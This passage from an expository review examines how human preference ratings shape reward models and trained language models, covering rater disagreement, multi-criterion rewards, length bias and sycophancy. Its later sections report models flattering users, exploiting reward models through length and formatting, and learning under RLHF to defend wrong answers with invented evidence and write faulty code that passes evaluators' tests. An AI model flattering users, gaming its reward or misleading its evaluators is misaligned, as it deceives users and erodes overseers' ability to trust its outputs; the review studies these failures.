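Here y is 1 if a rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer B, the best prediction on average is 0.7, so a judge can learn the split even if each pair has only one rating. With 50,000 ratings in total, one rating on each of 50,000 prompts gave more accurate predictions than ten on each of 5,000, although the training methods also differed. The ratings came from another language model playing varied characters, so it is not yet known whether this works as well with human raters.

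### What happens when outlying ratings go

Filtering makes the dispute concrete. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest preferences for each pair in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and discarded the rest. If those three still spanned more than two points, they dropped the whole pair. Here are two cases, the first invented and the second theirs:

| Original preferences | Three closest | Result |
|---|---|---|
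| −3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | The second response is "better" |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Pair dropped |

If disagreement is noise, the −3 in the first case is probably a slip or comes from a rater who missed a fault the others saw. Removing it would make the label more accurate. The second pair would have no reliable label, so it would be better left out of training.

If the disagreement is real, the dataset now records a clear consensus for the second response even though one person in four strongly preferred the first. Dropping the other pair removes the kind of case from which a distributional reward model could learn that people are divided. Users will still send such prompts, and the reward model will have to score the responses.

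On either view, agreement after filtering is weak evidence about the raters. Removing outlying ratings and widely split pairs raised kappa for these preferences from 0.489 to 0.843, and also removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Some of this increase is automatic, as with the *HelpSteer2* ratings discussed earlier. If five people each choose between two responses by tossing a coin, at least three will choose the same one, so keeping three matching choices gives perfect agreement by chance. The unfiltered 0.489 is a better guide to how far two of these raters would agree on a new pair.

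Wang and colleagues don't treat all disagreement as noise. For *HelpSteer2*, they accepted differences of up to two points because these can reflect personal preference. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, they attribute a large disagreement either to a very subjective task or to raters missing something important. Their filter treats both cases the same way, though it makes more sense for disputes about facts, which someone can check, than for disputes about length.

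Asking the dissenting rater again days later would help to distinguish a real preference from a slip. A rater who repeats the choice probably has a real preference or a stable misunderstanding. One who reverses it may have slipped the first time, or may have had no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings reflect no real preference.

One small test suggests that raters often change their choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how models should use remembered details about a user, ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called their choice "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the stronger preferences to test reward models.

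Ten people are too few for a precise figure, but a figure like this would limit how often any two raters could agree. Someone who picks a given response 80% of the time will repeat their own choice in 68% of cases, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with exactly the same leaning would also agree in only 68% of cases, even if their values did not differ.

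## What is lost when several criteria become one score?

Raters for *WebGPT* spent about ten minutes on each comparison, but Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the final choice. They also merged "much better" with "better", which left three possible labels: the first answer won, the second won, or they tied.

Training the reward model on some of the raters' more detailed judgements did not make it much more accurate, but the test measured only how well it predicted the final choice. If the model had become better at recognising why an answer was bad, its score would not have improved unless it also predicted more of those choices correctly.

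To see what a choice leaves out, suppose that a rater's overall judgement is a weighted sum:

overall = w_R × relevance + w_F × factuality + w_C × completeness

In the Eiffel Tower example, choosing response A over response B shows that completeness outweighed relevance for that rater, but not by how much. With thousands of pairs that have different mixes of faults, a reward model can learn the average weight raters give each quality. This recovers some of what each choice leaves out, unless the same qualities nearly always occur together.

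### Separate rewards for separate faults

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled test of keeping criteria separate. They trained T5-large, a small language model, to answer questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with each one. Many of the questions were ambiguous. For example, Canada had two prime ministers in 1920, so a good answer to "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" names both.

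The model first learned from 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen raters then gave two kinds of feedback on its answers to about 2,850 other questions:

- **Marking faults.** Raters highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that was false or that the passages did not support. They also identified missing information. They did this for one answer per question.
- **Choosing overall.** Raters compared four answers to each question in pairs, considering every error they could find but without marking any.

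Each task took about six minutes per question. Wu and colleagues report that raters agreed more often about each kind of fault than about which answer was better. Two raters gave the same verdict on completeness 85% of the time. They judged 75% of answers incomplete, so they would agree about 63% of the time by chance, and their agreement corrected for chance is roughly 0.6. This is far above the 0.12 for omissions in *PrivacyAlign*, probably because Wu's raters could check answers against the passages and a human-written answer.

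The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault:

| Reward model | What it judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Each clause (text between commas or semicolons) | +1 if free of this fault, −1 if not |
| Factuality | Each sentence | +1 if free of this fault, −1 if not |
| Completeness | The whole answer | A number with no fixed range |

In simplified form, the combined reward for an answer was:

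R = 0.3 × (sum of relevance scores) + 0.5 × (sum of factuality scores) + 0.3 × completeness − drift penalty

The drift penalty is the usual one for moving too far from the starting model. The language model received each relevance score at the end of the clause and each factuality score at the end of the sentence, so it also learned where the faults were. The result is still a single number, but the weights are now visible and adjustable. The researchers, not the raters, set the weights by trying different combinations and choosing one that let all three scores rise during training.

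### Did separate rewards work better?

The researchers compared this model with one trained in the usual way on the raters' overall choices. Raters found the model with separate rewards more complete on 19.5% of 200 test questions, less complete on 9.5%, and equally complete on the rest. It also made fewer factual errors and wrote less text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.

Training on overall choices also reduced factual errors, but it made the other kind of fault more common than before training. In the Canadian example, the model trained this way gave both prime ministers and added when one of them had led the Conservative Party. The model trained with separate rewards stopped after giving their terms of office.

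Raters also chose which answer was better overall. They preferred the model with separate rewards on 61 questions (30.5%) and the model trained on overall choices on 49 (24.5%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. This is still a good result for separate rewards, because that model had not learned from overall choices.

The reward models differed more. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the overall preference model picked the raters' choice 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues say this supports their view that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than looking for one kind of fault.

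They may be right, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers ranked answers for completeness using corrected answers that raters had written, and never asked raters which of two answers was more complete. They matched each corrected answer to sentences in the passages, did the same for four answers from the model, and ranked those four by how much their matches overlapped with the corrected answer's. A formula like this is consistent, so its results should be easier to predict than people's choices. Less data does not explain the preference model's low score, since it learned from about 15,000 pairs and the completeness model from about 6,800.

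The comparison also changed two things at once, because the separate rewards both distinguished the kinds of fault and showed where each fault was. Another experiment in the same paper tested location alone. GPT-2, an older language model, continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and toxicity was the only criterion. Its average toxicity score was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward for the whole text, and 0.081 after training with a reward for every sentence. Some of the improvement in question answering may therefore come from locating faults rather than from keeping the criteria separate.

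### Relevance against completeness

With separate rewards, the researchers could change one weight and see what happened. They kept the weights for factuality and completeness fixed and trained three models with different weights for relevance:

| Weight for relevance | Average length in tokens | Clauses without relevance faults | Sentences without factual faults | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
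| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

Lowering the weight on relevance made answers longer, more complete and more factual, but less relevant. A small change in this weight can determine whether a digression raises the total score, which helps explain the result. Suppose the model adds this sentence to an answer: "The first world's fair took place in London in 1851, in a glass building called the Crystal Palace." If the passages support it, the sentence adds 0.5 points for factuality. Its two irrelevant clauses subtract 0.8 points at the highest weight, 0.6 at the middle one and 0.4 at the lowest. The sentence therefore lowers the total score by 0.3 points at the highest weight and 0.1 at the middle one, but raises it by 0.1 at the lowest.

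The researchers also removed one reward at a time. These results come from a different set of questions, so the first row differs slightly from the middle row above:

| Rewards used | Average length in tokens | Clauses without relevance faults | Sentences without factual faults | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 |
| No relevance | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 |
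| No factuality | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 |
| No completeness | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers came close to the 200-token limit. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly but made more things up. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012, it answered about $2 billion, but in the passage that figure was for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Without the completeness reward, answers were concise but left out useful background.

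The two tables rely on the reward models' outputs, which are often wrong. The relevance model's output matched the raters' labels on only 69.6% of clauses. All 20 of the mistakes the researchers examined concerned background information, on which guidelines differ widely. The researchers also read 30 sets of answers produced with the three weights, and 24 followed the pattern in the first table.

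The exact trade-off probably depends on the task. The answers were short, and the model could be both complete and accurate by copying from the supplied passages. A chat assistant that relies on memory has no passages to copy from, so a longer answer gives it more chances to make a mistake, and rewarding completeness could lower factuality instead of raising it. The conflict between completeness and relevance should be more general, since any attempt to include everything useful risks including something that isn't.

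### Training on scores, choices or both

Keeping criteria apart usually means scoring them, while the standard method uses choices. Wang and colleagues had both for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and their full results show what each kind of data adds. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
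| Scores for all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Choices, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues weighted the choices by multiplying the usual loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With this change, training on choices worked about as well as training on scores. They conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses everything the raters recorded.

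The result for all five qualities seems to contradict this, because adding scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity did not help. The researchers point out that training on helpfulness alone avoids conflicts between the five goals and the need to combine them afterwards. But RewardBench has only about 3,000 comparisons, so a difference of 0.6 points could be due to chance. Like the test for *WebGPT*, it also measures only whether a model picks the better response, not whether it can distinguish an incomplete response from a wrong one.

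Scores have a practical advantage that the benchmark doesn't measure. A model trained on scores from 0 to 4 usually predicts scores in that range, and a 4 still means a perfectly helpful response. The best model trained on choices gave the benchmark's responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard every response below a certain quality therefore needs a model trained on scores.

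### Choices made for conflicting reasons

Preference data that records raters' choices without their reasons is most likely to mislead a reward model when raters want different things. Suppose one rater picks a short response because it is brief, and another picks a long response to a similar prompt because it is thorough. If the dataset contains many pairs of both kinds, length and completeness will no longer predict which response wins. The reward model will then rely on any feature that still does, even one unrelated to quality.

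Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant patterns, such as text formatting. Specifying in advance what a good response to each prompt should do helped them avoid such conflicts. They argue that preference datasets have a basic flaw because they contain two responses but not the difference that mattered. They give no figures for these experiments and left them out of the main paper as "under-studied".

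They did measure the effect of giving raters explicit criteria. A language model listed the qualities that a good response to each prompt should have and wrote a short guideline for judging it. The researchers then trained reward models on pairs that raters had checked with different amounts of help. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks:

| What raters had | Improvement |
|---|---|
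| The conversation and both responses | 0.4 |
| The same, plus criteria for the prompt | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI tools and detailed rules for using them | 3.2 |

The criteria added 0.7 points. This is weak evidence, because each row used a different set of pairs, and models trained on the unchecked sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. Fact-checking probably accounts for much of the larger gain in the last row. In all three cases the reward model learned only from the raters' choices, so any benefit came from better choices and not from recording the reasons for them.

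The reward models trained by Liu and colleagues are strong evidence that a single score can work well. They were trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million pairs, most of which AI models had filtered or relabelled, guided by human judgements. The main model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. On pairs from one benchmark in which the worse response has the more attractive style, the main model was right 86.5% of the time, and none of nine earlier reward models exceeded 62.8%. Enough carefully checked choices can therefore teach a reward model to separate substance from style without labels for either. Liu and colleagues still doubt that one reward model can represent everyone's preferences.

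Conflicting reasons for a preference could matter more when developers repeat the training cycle. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* that a choice records only the quality that mattered most. They expect the model to then write more responses with that quality, which developers reward again in the next round, so the other qualities lose influence. GPT-4o's guesses about which qualities explained the preferences drifted away from the original mix over several rounds.

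To prevent this, the researchers assigned target qualities to each new prompt, kept the overall mix of qualities the same as in the original data, and told the model which ones to aim for. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a model judge and adjusts for length, rose by 2.11 percentage points more than with ordinary repeated training. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the original preferences came from UltraFeedback, where a language model judged the responses. The study does not show that human raters' choices lose information in the same way.

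### Reward models with several criteria

Many recent reward models score criteria separately and use overall choices to learn how to combine them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes an influential example called ArmoRM. It is trained in two stages. The model first learns to predict a score for each criterion. The developers then freeze that part and train a small additional layer on choices between responses, using the Bradley-Terry loss. This layer sets the weights:

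score = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g_k r_k

Each r is the response's score on one criterion, and each g is that criterion's weight for the current prompt. The weights can change with the prompt, so brevity could count for a lot in answering a yes-or-no question and much less in writing an essay. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, used the same three weights for every question.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one model to produce both an overall score, learned from choices between responses, and a separate score for each quality. Learning the separate scores makes the overall score harder to exploit with text that scores well without being good, and learning from choices makes the separate scores more accurate when few detailed ratings are available. This fits *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where the model trained on scores and then choices did better than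 models trained on either alone.

Developers can also train a range of language models, each giving the criteria different weights. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, did this with data from Wu and colleagues, pairing overall preference with relevance, factuality or completeness. Emphasising one of these criteria did not greatly reduce the score for overall preference. This is encouraging, but the scores came from reward models, and these raters' overall choices had proved difficult to predict. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not combine criteria as a weighted sum.

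*Open Rubric System* (2026) keeps criteria visible by comparing responses one criterion at a time and combining the results outside the model, where developers can inspect and edit the rules. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaces the single score with a range of possible scores, which can show that people disagree but not which criterion they disagree about.

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) filters training pairs by comparing the gap between the two responses on one chosen criterion with the gap in their overall quality. It discards pairs with a large overall gap but a small gap on the criterion, because something else probably explains the preference, such as a stronger model having written one response. It also discards pairs in which the response that does better on the criterion is worse overall. This gives a cleaner signal about the criterion, but it removes the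 cases that show when other qualities should outweigh it. If the criterion is completeness, for example, a model trained only on the remaining pairs could learn that a more complete response is always better.

### Does a single choice capture more than a list?

One argument for asking raters for a single choice is that it reflects everything they noticed, while a list of criteria covers only what the researchers thought of. Movva and colleagues' results support this, since a reward model trained on the full text predicted raters' choices better than a list of 32 features did.

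A rater can also judge how much a fault matters in context, as in the Euro 2024 example, while fixed weights give a wrong date the same penalty whatever the user asked. The medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how badly a sum of separate requirements can fail.

But an overall choice also includes the rater's mistakes. If a rater misses an error because the response sounds confident, the choice records approval of the whole response, including the error. Asking about factual errors separately at least makes the rater look for them. Wu and colleagues also found that raters liked answers from a model trained on three criteria at least about as much as those from a model trained on overall choices, which suggests that a list of criteria doesn't have to miss something important. Their task was narrow, though, and three criteria might cover much less of what people want from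 a story or personal advice.

The best argument for recording a separate score for each quality is that developers change their priorities. The InstructGPT researchers reordered theirs after collecting training data based on the old order. If raters had also scored each quality separately, the researchers could have tried new weights without collecting the comparisons again.

Separate scores seem most useful for identifying what is good or bad about a response, and overall choices for learning how much each quality matters. In the study by Wu and colleagues, each kind of judgement took about six minutes per question, so a team with a fixed budget could cover only half as many questions if it collected both. No published experiment seems to have tested whether collecting both is worthwhile for a modern chat model, with total rating time held equal and new raters judging the results.

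## How do raters' criteria change the trained model?

Developers train a reward model on raters' choices, then train the language model on the reward model's scores. A small preference in the raters' choices can grow at each step.

Rejection sampling can amplify a slight preference among raters. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer, and raters pick the longer one 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer response would score 0.23 higher. Rejection sampling keeps only the highest-scoring response, so it would never keep the shorter one, even though raters would pick it 44.3% of the time.

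Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty is gentler. In theory, the average reward after the penalty is highest when:

p_new ∝ p_start × e^(r ÷ β)

Here r is the reward model's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the starting model writes both responses equally often, the trained model would write the longer one about 10 times as often with β at 0.1, and about 300 times as often with β at 0.04. Real training usually doesn't go this far. Still, a slight preference among raters can become something the model does almost every time, even if the reward model matches the raters' preferences perfectly.

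### Longer responses

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, followed a preference for length through every step. They trained reward models on three public datasets and used them to train language models with 7 billion parameters. Only one of the datasets, the comparisons from *WebGPT*, contains choices by hired raters. It gave these results:

| Step | What the researchers measured | Result |
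|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | How often the longer answer won | 55.7% |
| Reward model | Correlation between length and score among answers to the same question | 0.72 |
| Trained language model | Average length before and after training | 100 and 230 tokens |

To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. Improvements other than length would raise the rewards within these groups. Those rewards rose by only 0.02, out of a total increase of 0.82, so about 98% of the gain came from writing longer answers.

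A longer answer can be more complete, so the 98% of the gain attributed to length was not necessarily all padding. The figure is also uncertain, because few of the trained model's answers were short enough to compare with the original ones. With a drift penalty three times as strong, the two sets of answers overlapped more in length, and 15% of a much smaller gain came from something other than length.

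Training on the same raters' choices could also produce shorter answers. In one test, Singhal and colleagues kept all the choices but added artificial pairs in which the losing response came from a different prompt. The correlation between length and score fell to 0.35, the reward model predicted raters' choices slightly better, and the trained model's answers averaged 139 tokens. In another test, they changed only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the language model, by rescaling the scores during training, and answers averaged 128 tokens.

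Model judges chose the answers from both tests over the 230-token ones 49% of the time. These judges may be biased towards long answers, but that bias would have helped the 230-token ones. Most of the extra length therefore seems to have come from how the researchers trained the reward model and used its scores, rather than from what raters wanted.

The reward model probably relied on length because length is easy to learn. Its confidence was low on most pairs, and where it was high, the model tended to favour the longer answer, even when raters had chosen the shorter one. When the researchers removed pairs until long and short answers won equally often, the preference for length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little besides length from the raters' choices, although removing pairs also left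 it with less training data.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the one trained with the reward model. Length alone doesn't explain this result, because the formula-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive text, so the model had to add content to make its answers longer.

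Length still misled some reward models in 2025. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on RM-Bench, where the wrong response is a copy of a correct one with a small error added, sometimes a single word. They trained one reward model on the English part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* and one on the part in other languages. These are the shares of pairs in which each preferred a short correct response to different wrong ones:

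| Wrong response | English data | Data in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with headings, lists or bold text | 54.9% | 76.7% |

Both reward models started from the same language model, so the difference must come from the data. The cause could be the raters, who worked for different companies, or the prompts and responses they judged. The weakness is not inevitable, since the reward model Liu and colleagues trained on carefully checked pairs largely avoided it.

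### Higher benchmark scores

Training on raters' choices can also make a model much better, at least by the usual tests. Wang and colleagues used their two reward models and an earlier one to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that could already follow instructions well:

| Data behind the reward model | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
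| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, English | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, other languages | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

On WildBench, the best of the trained models improved by about 10 points in both creative writing and programming, but by only 4 points in data analysis and maths. The researchers think their dataset has too few data analysis and maths tasks.

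Language models scored all three tests, so the results don't show directly that people would prefer the new responses. Some of the gain could come from style, because a model judge may reward the same length and formatting that the reward model did. The English reward model produced larger gains than the one for other languages. It was also much more sensitive to length, but a simpler explanation for the difference is that the second model was trained with prompts in other languages, and these tests are mainly in English. A gain of 25 points on Arena Hard is too large to dismiss as style without evidence. Having human raters compare responses of similar length could show how much of the gain remains.

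### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in raters' choices. For 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness. The researchers then used a regression to find which features predicted the response that raters preferred.

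Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, but which quality they favour when agreement and truthfulness conflict is a separate question.

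Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts that stated 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a response that convincingly agreed with the user and one that explained why the user was wrong. They usually chose the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model for Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the agreeing response higher nearly half the time for the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful response corrected the user without explaining why, the reward model scored the agreeing one higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

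This test was demanding because the crowdworkers could not look anything up and the agreeing responses were unusually persuasive. The researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts using another reward model. But the crowdworkers had no personal stake in the misconception, so they might have been more willing to accept a correction than a user who believes it.

Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 responses with Claude 2's reward model made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat a user's mistake, whereas the reinforcement learning used to train Claude 2 made such repetition more common. The two procedures started from different models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the outcome evidently depends on more than the reward model's flaws. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

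Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined those earlier stages in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Three tests measured how often the models gave up a correct answer when a user objected, how often they agreed with a user's opinions, and how often they flattered or excused users who asked for advice.

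Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The average change over all nine was only 0.3 points. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it, acquired from ordinary text and from imitating example responses. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

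These results show that a model can become sycophantic even when preference training contributes little, but raters may still have played a part. Language models trained on preferences wrote many of the example responses and could have passed on habits that raters had encouraged. The study also doesn't test the full process described above, because it had no separate reward model that the language model could learn to exploit. It used methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on chosen and rejected responses.

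A further complication is that agreeing with users is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account when they re-examined three datasets of human choices. A language model judged how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Here is how often the preferred response agreed more, equally or less than the other one:

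| Dataset | More | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with valid claims. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap between preference for more agreement and preference for less was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts, but only 3.4 points in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so raters slightly preferred the response that agreed less. Users may well be more forgiving of flattery than hired raters are, though the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

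Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. This fairly describes the raters, but it doesn't show that the effect on a model would be small. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. The raters for *WebGPT* had a slightly weaker preference for longer answers, and training on their choices more than doubled the length of the model's answers. Agreement may be harder for a reward model to detect than length, in which case training would amplify it less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, so the size of the effect is unknown.

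They did run a related experiment with a model judge in place of raters. They wrote two sets of grading instructions for each of 20 values, one that emphasised the value and one that emphasised its opposite. The instructions for supportiveness, for example, rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions and measured how often it agreed with users when it shouldn't:

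| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the instructions emphasised the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

This is good evidence that the wording of a criterion can make a model more sycophantic and that the effect grows with training. It doesn't show that this is common, because the researchers chose values likely to have this effect. Among twenty values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Even the values the researchers chose had less effect than giving the model information about the user. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a short user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points without any training.

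### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model involved ratings from users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a GPT-4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

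Unlike paid raters, users who give thumbs ratings follow no guidelines, see only one response, rate when they feel like it, and are often judging a reply about themselves. OpenAI describes rewards from many sources, covering correctness, safety, adherence to its Model Spec and what users like, but doesn't explain where the primary reward signal came from. Nor does it say that paid raters had kept the model honest until users' ratings outweighed theirs.

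OpenAI's account is an early assessment and gives no figures. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. Training the same model with and without the thumbs reward would show how much that reward mattered, but OpenAI reports no such test.

OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it tested the model before release, and approval is a poor way to find a fault that it helps to create. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

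### Wrong answers that convince people

Training could also make a model better at seeming right without making it right more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

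People then judged whether the model was right, without knowing whether they were seeing it before or after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with different reward models:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
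|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from judgements made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the models more, although the models were right hardly more often than before. With the first reward model, the error rate of people's judgements rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

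The trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on running their own tests, and the programs often passed them all. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its mistake was easier to find. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort.

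Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Optimisation therefore produces convincing errors only when wrong answers can be rewarded.

It is less clear how far raters are to blame for that reward. For the programs, the researchers had no reward model trained on people's choices. They rewarded the model for passing two simple tests because they had noticed that the students usually judged a program by trying a few such tests. This shows what happens if passing a few quick checks becomes the criterion. For the first version of the question task, the original judges had been told to do their best and had as long as they wanted, so haste can't explain the flaw. They may still have missed errors, or the reward model may have learned to recognise a good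 argument without learning to check it against the passage.

The time limit probably makes the effect look larger than it would be with careful readers, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need 15 minutes to read. In practice, though, many ratings are hurried, and few raters have a passage to check against. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and a much stronger model might make fewer mistakes or make mistakes that are harder to spot.

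### Confident guesses

As earlier sections showed, raters tend to mark down uncertain answers and overlook errors in confident ones. Together, these habits could teach a model to guess. But Sharma and colleagues found that raters also reward truthfulness, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that RLHF makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) therefore overstates this effect when it says that RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct.

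This can happen even with good guidelines. LAION's rule puts a correct answer above "I don't know" and an incorrect answer below it. Suppose raters follow the rule faithfully but notice only some errors. If p is the chance that a guess is right, and c is the chance that a rater notices a wrong one, then a guess beats "I don't know" with probability:

p + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Suppose raters prefer a guess to "I don't know" unless they notice that the guess is wrong. If they notice every error, a guess with a 30% chance of being right wins 30% of comparisons, and a reward model should learn to prefer "I don't know". If they notice half the errors, the guess wins 65%. If they notice fewer than half, guessing wins most comparisons however unlikely it is to be right. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study seem to have missed well over half of the errors in confident responses. In this case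 the criterion is sound, and the model becomes overconfident because raters miss errors. Comparing reward models' scores for matched pairs of confident and hedged answers would show whether they have learned to favor confidence.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the main problem is instead the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess is worth making, as the earlier calculation showed. In one example, a model was asked to give the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Under that scoring, a random date would still do better on average than "I don't know", because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

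Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its ignorance. The exception was WildBench, where a model judge scores responses from 1 to 10. Even there, a judge following the instructions may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

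The argument about scoring is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. How much it explains about real models depends on how much developers train for these tests or use the scores to choose between versions of a model, and the paper doesn't measure either. The same arithmetic applies directly when developers use automatic right-or-wrong checks as a reward, without human raters.

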